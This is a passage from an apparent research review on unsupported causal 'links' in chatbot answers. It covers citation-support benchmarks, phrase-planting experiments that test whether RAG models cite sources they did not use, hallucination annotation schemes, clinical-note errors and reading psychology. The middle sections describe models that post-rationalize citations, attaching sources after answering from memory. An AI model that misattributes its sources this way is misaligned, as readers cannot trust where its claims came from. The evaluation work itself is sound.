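OpenAI had the most pairs with full support but also the most with none. Most of Gemini's pairs without full support had partial support, a category that would include joined sentences as well as claims that get a date or an amount half right. The judge's agreement with human experts is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers adjusted its prompts until its scores matched the experts' on 120 reports and then measured agreement on the same 120.

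The other two benchmarks give scores rather than percentages. OpenAI's deep research system scored highest on Han and colleagues' 0-to-10 scale for "information integrity", at 6.97, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning and web search at 6.92. Models without search scored between 1.07 and 2.33. The scale combines support with the accessibility, reliability and diversity of the sources, so 6.97 does not mean that sources supported 70% of the claims.

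Wu and colleagues tested the newest systems, on 40 tasks. Their evidence scores, out of 100, were 86.1 for GPT-6 in ChatGPT Deep Research, 83.6 for LongCat, 76.6 for Kimi K3, 69.6 for Claude Opus 5, 46.1 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 39.6 for Qwen 3.8 Max. These scores combine ratings of single reports with comparisons between reports, and the judge looked up only claims that could change its assessment. The four benchmarks therefore can't show whether citation support has improved since 2025, but they do show large differences between systems tested at the same time.

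### Bad synthesis and bad facts

None of the four benchmarks reports how often a system joins supported facts with an unsupported link. Narayanan Venkit et al. and Fan et al. count such links together with other unsupported claims.

Han and colleagues partly separate sourcing from reasoning. Besides checking claims, they have a judge rate the report's "analytical soundness", based partly on whether all claims follow from earlier facts and reasoning without logical leaps. The two scores can differ sharply. GPT-5.2 with reasoning but no web search scored 6.21 for soundness and 2.11 for integrity, while OpenAI's deep research system scored 5.33 and 6.97. Good sourcing evidently doesn't guarantee good reasoning. But the soundness score covers much more than the links between claims, and the judge rates the whole report without counting the faulty inferences.

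The claim checks in the same benchmark can also miss links. If a claim needs outside evidence but the report gives no identifiable source for it, the claim is classed as "unknown source". The benchmark excludes these claims from the share that pass, so they lower only a separate coverage score. A chatbot's own causal inference could easily end up in this class. In a concluding section, it might instead count as a recap, which needs no evidence. The classifier that sorts the claims had an F1 score of about 68% against human labels, so it is hard to predict how it will classify a given link.

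The researchers also did not test whether their judge can detect a false causal claim. Of the 100 claims that people checked, 82 had support and only five did not. To get more bad claims, the researchers negated supported ones or changed their numbers. The judge classified 88.5% of the resulting claims correctly, but a judge that can detect a changed number may still miss a causal link that the source doesn't support.

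Wu and colleagues go furthest, scoring evidence, reasoning and synthesis separately. LongCat was 2.5 points behind ChatGPT Deep Research on evidence but 7.8 points ahead on reasoning. Claude Opus 5 scored 69.6 for evidence and 52.0 for reasoning. However, the reasoning score is based entirely on a judge deciding which of two reports reasons better, so the scores could stay the same even if every system made twice as many unsupported inferences.

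Evidence and reasoning also overlap more than they appear to. Gemini's report on removing alcohol from wine described the spinning cone column but cited a study of a different process, GoLo. This is a false link of identity, since it treats facts about one process as facts about another, but it lowered a rating for evidence. The judge also agreed with a human reviewer less often on evidence (58.75% of 80 pairs of reports) than on reasoning (78.75%). Giving the judge the results of its source checks left its overall agreement unchanged, at 69 of the 80 pairs.

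*CompareDR* already contains most of what an evaluator would need to calculate a rate for links. Its instructions for breaking up a report require the model to keep each "because" or "therefore" as a relation between a premise and a conclusion, if the text actually asserts the inference. These relations currently guide the comparison, and the judge treats them as unverified. An evaluator could apply the rule about joint evidence and missing premises to each one and report the share that pass.

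### Whether the model used the source it cites

A cited page can support a statement even though the model didn't use the page to produce it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The model answers from what it learned in training, then finds a document that supports the answer.

Their example is the question "What is the capital of Germany?" One document states that Berlin is the capital, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model used the first document to answer and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answered from its training and then found the first document, the answer and citation look exactly the same, but the citation is unfaithful. A model that matches words might also cite the nightlife document, and that citation would be both unfaithful and unsupported.

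Wallat and colleagues define a citation as faithful if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. For bridging claims, treating support and use separately is more useful, because a model can rely on a source for two facts and then add a link between them that the source does not contain.

If a system writes the answer first and searches for supporting documents afterwards, those documents cannot have influenced the answer. Real use is harder to check when a model has the documents available while it writes, because reading the answer does not reveal whether the model used them.

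#### The planting experiment

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The experiment rests on a simple requirement: if a citation shows where a statement came from, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not move it. It had these steps:

1. They took 1,444 real questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, retrieved five short Wikipedia passages for each, and had the model write an answer with citations.
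2. They picked a phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words) long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They added the phrase to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it. This was a random document, one that the model had judged relevant but never cited, or one that it had cited for something else.
4. They ran the model again with the altered document.
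5. Where the same statement reappeared, which happened in 63% to 70% of cases, they counted how often the model now cited the altered document for it.

The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The paper's abstract describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness. However, 57% is how often the model accepted a planted phrase in the condition with the highest rate, which does not establish that 57% of its ordinary citations are unfaithful.

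#### The 2026 reproduction

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

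Their control is to run the model on the same documents without the planted words and subtract the result:

attributable rate = P(cites the altered document, with the phrase) − P(cites it, without the phrase)

The control removes the inserted phrase. When the phrase was in a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite, this restores the original input exactly. The model's output was deterministic, so it would give the original answer again without citing that passage, which makes the control rate zero by construction. For a random passage, the control rate has to be measured, because swapping in the passage might itself lead the model to cite it. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.

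When the altered passage was one the answer already cited elsewhere, the model cited it somewhere in the answer in 79% to 90% of cases. This doesn't show that the planted words led to the citation, because the figure was 100% in the control without them, since the researchers had chosen passages the model cited. They therefore count only citations of the altered passage for the particular claim that supplied the phrase.

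The table compares the two studies on Natural Questions, using the strict count for the reproduction.

| Where the phrase was planted | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% | 10.8% |
| A relevant passage the answer did not cite | 57% | 14.0% |
| A passage cited for something else | 55% | 13.0% |

On Khan and Bhuyan's main measure, which uses uncited passages, the rate was also 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, two other Wikipedia-based datasets. It was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web text. The researchers summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. That fits two of the three datasets, but the three combined give 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight.

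#### Why the two studies differ

The missing control does not explain the drop from 57% to 14%, because the control is zero for uncited passages. Part of the drop comes from the denominator, since Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the old statement reappeared, whereas Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If the original study had counted the remaining cases as failures to follow the phrase, its 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%, still far above 14%.

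The rules for citing probably matter more. In the reproduction, each sentence had to end with exactly one citation, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original one. Command R+ can attach several citations to one phrase, so it could keep the right citation and also cite the altered document.

Command R+ also works in stages. It predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite before it writes the answer. That step would often reject a random document with a stray phrase at the end but would keep a relevant one. This might explain why the two studies nearly agree on random passages but not on relevant ones. The studies also differed in their models, retrieval methods and choice of phrase, and nobody has changed these one at a time.

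Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise an objection that applies to both studies. Once the phrase is planted, the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The objection is strongest for a planted phrase that states the whole answer and weaker for a fragment such as "Heath Ledger plays the". The researchers have not checked by hand how often each reading applies. The test shows that a copied phrase can change which passage a model cites, but this is only indirect evidence about where the answer came from.

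#### Reinforcement learning on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen with three search agents built from it: Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. All three were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers matching a reference.

The training brought no detectable improvement. On Natural Questions the agents followed the planted phrase in 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of cases, against 14.0% for the original model. R-Search was worse than the original on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a seven-point change, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

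The reward plausibly explains this, since an agent earns full marks for a correct answer whichever passage it cites. Still, the comparison has weaknesses. The agents had learned to search over several turns, but here they received five fixed passages, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. The researchers also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they lack a model trained on the same data by other means. They suggest penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows a planted phrase, but have not tried it.

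### What the two tests reveal about a link

A cited source can support a claim without having been used to produce it, or be used without supporting it. In the table, the survey of evening visits supports the link, but the town's original record does not.

| | The model relied on the source | The model did not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The source backs the link | The model read in the survey that the extra visits fell in the new hours, and drew the cause from that. | The model assumed that longer hours bring visitors, wrote the cause, and attached the survey afterwards. |
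| The source does not back the link | The model took both facts from the town's record and added the cause itself. | The model wrote the sentence from memory and attached the record because it mentions hours and visits. |

The lower left cell contains the typical bridging claim, where the model used the source but the source does not support the claim. Making the model's citations more faithful would not remove this error, and only a check for support could find it. In the upper right cell, the source supports the claim but the model did not use it. A reader who opens the survey finds the link confirmed and has no reason to object to this answer. But the model would have written the same sentence without the survey, and that sentence could be wrong about another library, where visitors may have come by bus. An evaluator who keeps a claim-by-claim audit trail should therefore record support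 and use separately.

Neither planting study measured post-rationalization of links. Wallat and colleagues planted mostly names or short concepts, and Khan and Bhuyan chose the four consecutive words with the most letters, regardless of meaning. Links may do worse because they take most of their vocabulary from the facts they join. A model that chooses citations by matching words will easily find a page that mentions both facts, whether or not the page relates them.

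Wallat and colleagues propose, but did not test, another requirement that seems better suited to links. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it another way. For the library answer, an evaluator could replace the longer hours with a repainted reading room, leave the visitor figures alone, and ask again. If the new answer attributes the rise to the repainting, the model is probably adding a cause wherever a change comes before a rise. If the causal wording disappears, the link depended on the mention of longer hours, though the model may still have supplied the cause from general knowledge. The evaluator would also need to rerun the unaltered version several times, since a model with any randomness in its output may drop "as a result" even when the document has not changed.

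## Labelling and counting unsupported links by hand

To estimate how common unsupported links are, people first have to find and label some. Their counts depend heavily on the annotation guide, the written instructions on what to mark and how to label it. Two teams with different guides could report very different rates for the same answers.

### The "discourse link error"

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses a separate label, "discourse link error", for mistakes in how a summary connects statements, for example in their order in time or as cause and effect. In the paper's example, according to the source, scientists sequenced the DNA of Ebola, identified possible vaccines and then ran successful trials. The faulty summary puts the trials before the sequencing.

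Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,942 sentences from 2,250 machine-written news summaries. They read each sentence within its summary, decided whether it was factual, and if not, chose one or more error types. Agreement on whether a sentence was factual was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the type of error was only 0.39, which the researchers calculated only for sentences that all three workers had judged not factual. The paper also reports a figure of 0.86 for agreement between the workers' majority verdict and one expert's on 20 summaries, which doesn't measure how well individual workers agreed with each other. It suggests that majority voting removes much of the noise in their labels.

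Link errors made up 3% of all errors, compared with 36% for wrong entities. There are several reasons to think 3% is too low. Pagnoni and colleagues looked for link errors between sentences, but 1,000 of the 2,250 summaries had only one sentence. The library answer is also a single sentence, so its "as a result" might have been given another label. Among the five systems that wrote longer summaries, the share ranged from 0% to 9%. When most workers chose the link label, the dissenter sometimes chose "wrong relation" or "wrong entity" instead. The altered sentences used to catch careless workers contained negations, swapped pronouns, scrambled words and sentences from other articles, but no bad links, so a worker who stopped paying attention to links after the qualification test could have gone undetected.

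Researchers still use the category. *InFi-Check* (2026) produces link errors for a fact-checking dataset by reversing a logical relationship. *HALoGEN* (2025) sorted errors in newer models' summaries by Pagnoni and colleagues' types and found that wrong entities and predicates were common. But it first split the summaries into atomic statements, which can remove links, and it sorted only "intrinsic" errors, which distort the source instead of adding to it. An invented cause that the source doesn't contradict would probably have received no type.

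### What to mark

Labels are less informative when they cover more text. Pagnoni and colleagues tried rating whole summaries in a pilot, but annotators agreed less and the ratings did not show where the error was. Labelling sentences is better, but if an annotator marks the library sentence "unsupported", readers can't tell whether the problem is the date, the 18% or the cause.

Many projects therefore ask annotators to highlight the faulty words. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this in *RAGTruth* for 17,790 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. Two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, but their agreement on which words to highlight was only 78.8%. Neither figure is corrected for chance. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked errors in the same texts, and their highlights matched with an F1 score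 of 0.28 to 0.34. When the type of error also had to match, the score fell to between 0.11 and 0.20.

Links are especially hard to highlight consistently. One annotator may mark "as a result", another "visits rose 18%" and a third the whole sentence, though all three have noticed the same problem. It is simpler to give annotators the link items described earlier and ask them to judge each one. They should also see the full answer and be able to add links that the extraction missed.

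Finding a link may be easier than judging it. In *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), four annotators highlighted inference steps in summary passages. Agreement averaged 0.78 between two annotators and 0.79 between annotators and Claude Opus 4.8. When Jacovi and colleagues asked people whether a step followed from earlier ones, agreement was only 0.46. The texts and tasks were different, so the gap proves little, but it is a reason to have annotators find the links in one pass and judge them in another, so that researchers can tell at which stage they disagree.

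### Which evidence to allow, and common knowledge

A guide should list the documents that count as evidence and specify whether annotators may search further. Deciding what annotators may take for granted is harder.

Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, had two linguists check summaries of everyday conversations by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B. One of the researchers then sorted the errors and introduced a category called "circumstantial inference", for claims that the conversation makes plausible but does not directly support. In one example, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. About 38% of the two models' errors were of this kind, compared with 1% of the errors made by BART, an older model.

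The linguists' highlights matched with an F1 score of 66.94%. That score covers only the marking of errors, because one person sorted them alone. The comparison with BART is also weaker than it looks, because the errors in BART's summaries were marked in earlier projects by other annotators with other instructions. Circumstantial inference doesn't quite match bridging claims either. It includes family relationships like Peyton's but not events in the wrong order, which count as "logical errors".

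The instructions told the linguists to mark new information only if it was "neither common knowledge nor a logical inference". This exempts the most plausible links. An annotator could accept the library answer on the grounds that everyone knows longer hours bring in visitors. Without the exemption, the linguists would have counted more errors. The 38% share could have risen or fallen, because the exemption also covers harmless additions of common facts. The linguists also seem to have applied the exemption inconsistently, since they marked a summary for writing "Joe Biden" where the speaker had said only "Biden".

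Existing automatic detectors based on question answering or entailment did no better than guessing on these summaries, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on sound and on faulty summaries) of 40% to 50%. A plain ChatGPT prompt achieved 73% on the older models' summaries but only 60% on those by GPT-4 and Alpaca. Ferracane and colleagues raised accuracy on the newer models' summaries to 70% by using a separate prompt for each type of error and then checking each suspect phrase again. They also report a marked improvement on circumstantial inference. The method was still poor at finding the exact words, with an F1 score of 33%.

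Annotators can mark and tag common-knowledge claims instead of exempting them. Niu and colleagues count unsupported details that may be true as hallucinations, but tag them "implicit_true". The tag applies to 13.5% of all highlighted passages, and to 25% to 37% of those in answers to questions, depending on the model. Users of the data can include or exclude these passages.

*FaithBench* shows how far such a choice can move a result. Its annotators labelled each hallucination "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign". If only unwanted ones count, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained a hallucination, the fourth-lowest rate of ten models. If all three count, the figure is 84%, and the model drops to joint seventh. (The benchmark includes only summaries on which automatic detectors tended to disagree, so both rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary summaries.)

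Annotators still disagree when they use the extra labels. Agreement was 0.748 on clear cases but fell to 0.58 once "questionable" became a separate class and "benign" counted as consistent. Before the annotators discussed their differences, agreement was sometimes as low as 0, even though most were specialists in hallucination detection. Researchers should report agreement from before any discussion, because it shows how reliable a new annotator working alone would be.

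### Separate labels for type and harm

A label such as "subtle" mixes up what kind of error a claim is with how easy it is to notice. RAGTruth combines "evident" or "subtle" with "conflict" or "baseless information" to form four types. According to the source in one of its examples, a couple divorced in 1968, and the woman had no contact with the surviving members of a band until a premiere in 2006. In the answer, the couple "later reconciled and attended" the premiere. The invented reconciliation joins two facts, but it has the same label, "evident introduction of baseless information", as an invented delivery service at a restaurant, so these labels can't be used to count links.

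In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators mark whether a summary of a conversation contains each of ten errors. Three of these errors can involve links. "Wrong turn sequence" covers the order of the exchange. "Extrinsic context" covers outside explanations, as when a summary adds that someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". "Wrong linking" means joining the wrong items, though one example only attaches "roasted" to potatoes instead of beets. As automatic judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a balanced accuracy of about 73% on extrinsic context. On wrong linking, GPT-5 had 69% and Claude 54%, which is close to guessing.

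Naming an error type in the guide probably helps people find it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists to assess a chatbot's answers about the scientists' own papers, first freely and then with a checklist of error types. Only one scientist noticed invented citation details unprompted, but eight identified them with the checklist. The checklist made no difference for misinterpretations of a paper, which all ten had already found. The scientists were seeing the answers for the second time when they used the checklist, which may account for some of the improvement. The study had no separate category for unsupported links and did not measure whether the checklist led the scientists to flag sound statements.

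Harm needs its own label because a link of any type can be trivial or serious. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) classifies an error in medical notes as "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and "minor" otherwise. Other fields could use a similar rule, based on what a reader might do because of the claim.

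A guide for links could therefore have these instructions:

1. Judge each link item on the list, assuming that both ends are true. Add any link that the list has missed.
2. Use only the named documents. Copy out the passage that states or entails the link, or write "none".
3. Treat arithmetic and the meanings of words as part of the evidence, but not general tendencies.
4. If there is no such passage, mark the link unsupported, however likely it seems. Then add a tag if general knowledge makes it plausible.
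5. Record the type of link, such as cause or purpose. Use a different label for fabrications, and use both labels if both apply.
6. Mark the harm as major if the link could change a decision that the answer is meant to inform.

Here is a completed record for the library answer, assuming that the council asked the question to decide on evening staff:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Link | The extension of hours in January 2023 caused the 18% rise in visits |
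| Supporting passage | None |
| Verdict | Unsupported |
| Tag | Plausible from general knowledge |
| Type | Cause |
| Harm | Major |

As with tests of automatic judges, the training examples and hidden quality checks should include sound links as well as unsupported ones.

### Unsupported causes in clinical notes

Asgari and colleagues' study is useful for links because it is large and has a label for causes. Fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences in 450 clinical notes, most of which GPT-4 had written from transcripts of consultations. Two doctors compared each sentence with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%), of which 84 were major. The researchers divided the 191 into four types:

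| Type | Definition | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The model produces information that is not evidenced in the text | 82 | 43% |
| Negation | The output negates a clinically relevant fact | 56 | 30% |
| Contextual | The model mixes topics that are otherwise unrelated to the context | 33 | 17% |
| Causality | The model speculates about the cause of a condition without explicit support from the text | 20 | 10% |

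Twenty sentences out of 12,999 is about 0.15%, or one for every 22 or 23 notes. The true number of unsupported links is probably higher. The definition covers only the causes of medical conditions, so it leaves out a doctor's reason for prescribing a drug or the order in which symptoms appeared. The four counts add up to 191, which suggests that each sentence got a single type. If so, a sentence with both an invented drug and a false cause could count only as a fabrication. The software also highlighted the closest matches in the transcript for each part of a note. That helps a doctor check facts, but highlighting two facts may make the link between them look supported too.

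The overall rate of 1.47% combines results from 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, apparently including one in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves, so it does not describe any one system. One experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company whose prompts served as the baseline.

#### The prompt experiments

Each experiment used 25 consultations. In Experiment 3, the prompt told GPT-4 not to relate causes to medical conditions unless the physician had explicitly done so. The resulting notes contained four major and five minor hallucinations. Experiment 8 produced only one major hallucination, even though the published prompt no longer included the rule about causes. But the new prompt also requested a different format and asked GPT-4 to include all important negations and mark missing information as "unknown",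 so the improvement doesn't show that the rule was useless. Asgari and colleagues don't report the types of hallucination in Experiment 3, so there is no way to tell whether the rule prevented any false causes.

In Experiment 5, GPT-4 first extracted a list of concise facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list, a method the researchers call atomisation. Compared with Experiment 3, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, minor hallucinations from 5 to 29, and major omissions from 24 to 47.

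The paper does not break this increase down by type, so the result does not show that unsupported links caused it. Types are given only for all the experiments combined and for Experiments 8 and 11. Links are a possible cause, because a list of separate facts may no longer record that a headache began after a change of tablets, and the model might then guess how the facts fit together. But the list could just as easily have dropped a "not" and produced false negations.

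### Why the counts are hard to compare

These studies give very different impressions of how common unsupported links are.

| Study | Models | Closest label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Summarizers from 2020 or earlier | Discourse link error | 3% in the error breakdown |
| Ferracane and colleagues | GPT-4, Alpaca-13B | Circumstantial inference | About 38% of errors |
| Asgari and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 | Causality | 10% of hallucinated sentences |
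| Ramnath and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong linking, extrinsic context | Most hallucination types each appear in about 15% to 30% of summaries |

The labels cover different things, and the percentages are shares of different totals. The 20 causal errors in Asgari and colleagues' notes could be reported as a rate of 10% of hallucinated sentences, 0.15% of all sentences or, if each error was in a different note, 4.4% of notes.

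Shares of errors are particularly misleading as a measure of progress. If GPT-4 had made none of the 82 fabrications, the causal share would have risen from 10% to 18% even though the number of false causes stayed the same. A model that stops inventing facts can therefore appear to get worse at causal links. Ferracane and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, because GPT-4 made fewer errors overall than the older models.

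Other medical figures have different denominators. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial of software that writes notes from consultations, 47% of surveyed staff reported hallucinations. That is a share of users, each of whom may have seen many notes. One doctor's complaint that the tool "jumped to conclusions that were not my own" seems to be about unsupported links. *Beyond human ears* cites rates of about 1% to 3% for similar software and warns that they vary with how broadly each study defines a hallucination. A review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, cites a study that attributed more than 64% of medical hallucinations to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge, but advises caution because the figure comes from one study and dataset. Faulty reasoning can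 also produce a wrong dose or diagnosis, so the figure is not a count of unsupported links.

None of these counts measures how often current chatbots make unsupported links. The newest model in the table, Llama 3.3 70B, is from 2024, and Ding and colleagues' data on GPT-5 do not separate links from other additions. A usable rate would divide the number of unsupported links by the total number of links that annotators judged.

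The hallucination rates that developers quote for new models can't fill this gap if they come from short factual questions. If a question asks what year the library extended its hours, the correct answer is "2023", which contains no link between facts to get wrong. A model could answer every such question correctly and still write that visits rose "as a result" when asked how the library fared.

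## Why readers supply missing links themselves

Annotators can count only the unsupported links they notice. Psychologists who study reading have found that people routinely infer unstated connections between neighbouring sentences, so an annotator may supply a link without realising that it is missing from the evidence. But readers also check these connections against what they know, which should catch some of the bad ones.

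### What it costs to connect two sentences

In 1974, Susan Haviland and Herbert Clark timed readers supplying missing links, in experiments described in *Comprehension and the given-new contract* (Clark and Haviland, 1977). Sixteen people read pairs of sentences, one sentence at a time, and pressed a button when they felt they had understood. For example, "The beer was warm" followed either "Horace got some beer out of the car" or a sentence in which Horace got out some picnic supplies, which the reader had to assume included beer. Readers took an average of 835 milliseconds on the second sentence when the link was stated and 1,016 when they had to supply it.

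The direct version might have been faster simply because it repeated the word "beer", so the next experiment used the word in both versions. In one version, readers learned only that Horace was especially fond of beer, so the second sentence still had no particular beer to refer to. Readers again took longer with this version, averaging 1,168 milliseconds compared with 1,031 for the direct one.

In *Bridging*, Clark (1975) calls the added connection a bridge and argues that readers must build it to understand the text, since otherwise they can't tell what a phrase like "the beer" refers to. Bridges can also supply causes, reasons and consequences. In "John fell. What he did was trip on a rock," the second sentence presupposes that John did something, and readers infer that this is why he fell. According to Clark, readers build the plausible bridge that needs the fewest assumptions and treat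 it as part of what the writer meant.

Suppose a chatbot writes: "The library extended its hours in January 2023. The extra visitors filled the reading room." The first sentence doesn't mention extra visitors, so the shortest bridge between the two is that the longer hours attracted them. Attributing the visitors to a bus stop instead would require a fact that the answer left out. The reader therefore supplies an unsupported cause and, on Clark's account, will take it to be something the chatbot meant.

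The timing experiments mostly concern references to things, not causes, and they don't test whether people would notice a bad bridge. Another 1974 experiment, by Hornby, comes closer. People heard a sentence, saw a picture for a twentieth of a second, and judged whether the sentence was true of it. With a picture of a girl petting a cat, they might hear "It is the boy who is petting the cat," which asserts something false, or "It is the girl who is petting the dog," which takes something false for granted. They missed 39% of the errors in what was asserted and 72% of the errors in what was taken for granted. Clark and Haviland admit that asking people to judge a sentence true or false favours this result, because it directs attention to what the sentence asserts. Still, the result suggests that readers would scrutinise "the success of the longer hours surprised the council" less than "the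 longer hours raised visits".

### Remembering an inference as something read

Readers can later mistake their own inferences for part of the text. In a 1973 experiment, Johnson, Bransford and Solomon had people listen to short passages, including one about John fixing a birdhouse. Some heard that John was pounding the nail, others that he was looking for it. Neither version mentioned a hammer. On a later memory test, those who had heard about the pounding were more likely to believe they had heard a sentence saying he used a hammer.

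Causal connections between sentences affect memory. Keenan, Baillet and Brown (1984) paired a sentence about a boy's bruises with different opening sentences, ranging from one in which his brother beat him to one in which he visited a neighbour's house. The weaker the causal connection, the longer people took to read the second sentence. They remembered moderately connected pairs best. A common explanation is that the effort of inferring the missing link connects the two sentences in memory.

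A shared topic might produce such effects without any causal reasoning. To separate the effects of topic and cause, Wolfe, Magliano and Larsen (2005), in *Causal and Semantic Relatedness in Discourse Understanding and Representation*, wrote four openings for each of 32 final sentences. In one final sentence, Malcolm is carried unconscious to a hospital. An opening in which a stray baseball hits him on the head gives a good cause but uses few words associated with hospitals. Another opening, in which he is a family doctor, is related in topic but gives a poor cause. Causal relatedness affected both reading time and memory. Topic relatedness also affected memory, but it affected reading time only under some conditions.

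While reading the source, a rater who sees that the library extended its hours and that visits rose may infer that the longer hours caused the increase, then later remember reading it there. The chatbot's "as a result" would then look like an accurate report of the source.

Readers can also find an inferred link harder to retrieve after a delay than a stated one. Noordman, Vonk and colleagues, in *Causal Inferences and World Knowledge*, review experiments in which economists checked statements about causal relations in texts they had read. Immediately after the relevant sentence, the economists took 4,569 milliseconds if the text had stated the relation and 4,919 if they had to infer it. After the whole text, they took 4,656 and 5,950 milliseconds, respectively. This difficulty should limit how often raters misremember an inferred link as part of the source.

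### Which links readers make

Readers could draw endless inferences from any text, and psychologists have long disagreed about which ones they do draw. McKoon and Ratcliff's minimalist account (1992) allows only inferences that rest on easily available information and those that readers need to make sense of neighbouring sentences. In the constructionist account of Graesser, Singer and Trabasso (1994), readers are more active, using their goals and their knowledge of the world to try to explain what they read and build a coherent picture of the whole situation.

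Both accounts allow for the link in the library answer, because its two facts are next to each other and the connection is easy to find. They are more likely to differ on links between distant parts of a long answer. Noordman and colleagues think the dispute has narrowed, since "easily available" information can include earlier parts of the text, general knowledge and whatever the reader's goal brings to mind.

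The direction of the inference also matters. Baggett, Johnson and Graesser (1993), in *The Time Course of Generating Causal Antecedent and Causal Consequence Inferences*, showed people passages and tested how quickly they recognised words related to possible inferences. Given at least 400 milliseconds, readers inferred the causes of events, but they did not normally infer what would happen next. People who read that the library extended its hours would probably not predict more visitors, but if they then read that visits rose, they would look back for a reason and find the hours.

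### Checking a bridge against knowledge

Readers do not seem to accept every bridge they build. Singer and Ritchot (1996), in *The role of working memory capacity and knowledge access in text inference*, explain a model in which readers "validate" a causal bridge before accepting it. It has these steps:

1. The reader provisionally links two events, such as Julie taking an aspirin and her headache going away.
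2. The reader derives a general idea that would make the link reasonable, such as that aspirin relieves headaches.
3. The reader compares this idea with what they already know, and accepts the link if their knowledge supports it.

Singer, Halldorson and colleagues tested the model in 1992 with sentence pairs such as "Dorothy poured the bucket of water on the bonfire. The bonfire went out." In a control version, Dorothy only placed the bucket by the fire. People answered the question "Does water extinguish fire?" faster after reading the first version, which suggests they had already used this fact to make sense of the story.

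The researchers ruled out two simpler explanations. The first was that the word "poured" merely brought the answer to mind. In that case one sentence should have been enough, but the difference disappeared when people read only one sentence of either pair. The second was that people were still finishing their thoughts about the fire when the question arrived, but the difference remained when the question came at the end of a short story.

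Readers seem to validate purposes in the same way. In *Constructing and Validating Motive Bridging Inferences*, Singer and Halldorson (1996) had people read about a woman who leaves early for a birthday party and spends an hour shopping. They were quicker to confirm that birthday parties involve presents than people who read that she left the party early.

Readers also seem to make this check when the text states the link outright, as chatbots often do. Singer (1993), in *Causal Bridging Inferences*, joined the two events with "so" and included outcomes that conflicted with common knowledge. Singer (1996), in *Comprehending consistent and inconsistent causal text sequences*, reports that people answered the question about the underlying fact faster after both the sensible and the conflicting versions than after a control without a causal link. They had apparently consulted the fact even when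 it conflicted with the text. But a fast answer shows only that the reader had the fact in mind, not that they rejected the link.

Readers also differ in how well they connect statements that are far apart. In an earlier study that Singer and Ritchot summarise, people read that a spy threw a report in the fire and that ashes floated up the chimney. Those with a larger working memory, or quicker access to relevant knowledge, were better at answering whether the report had burned, but only when two other sentences came between these statements.

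### When readers skip the check

The bonfire experiments use facts that everyone knows, but Noordman and colleagues studied links that readers did not already know, including this one from a text about spray cans: "Chlorine compounds make good propellants, because they react with almost no other substance." The "because" makes sense only if a propellant must not react with the product in the can. Readers whose text had not stated this in advance took an average of 3,921 milliseconds, compared with 3,807 for readers whose text had, a difference that was not statistically significant. Working out the missing premise should have taken extra time. People seemed to do it only when a later question required it.

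In a follow-up, the text stated the opposite, that propellants must combine with the product. Of the participants asked to check the texts for possible improvements, 76% missed the contradiction, as did 45% of those told there might be an inconsistency. This is the closest result here to a rater's task, and the "because" statement conflicted with something on the same page.

A more specific goal helped readers infer the missing premise. When people knew beforehand that they would have to answer "How do spray cans work?", they spent about 0.7 seconds longer on the "because" sentence if the premise was missing, which suggests they were working it out. Expecting a question about another part of the text had no such effect. People also made the inference when they had to judge whether each sentence was consistent with the text before it.

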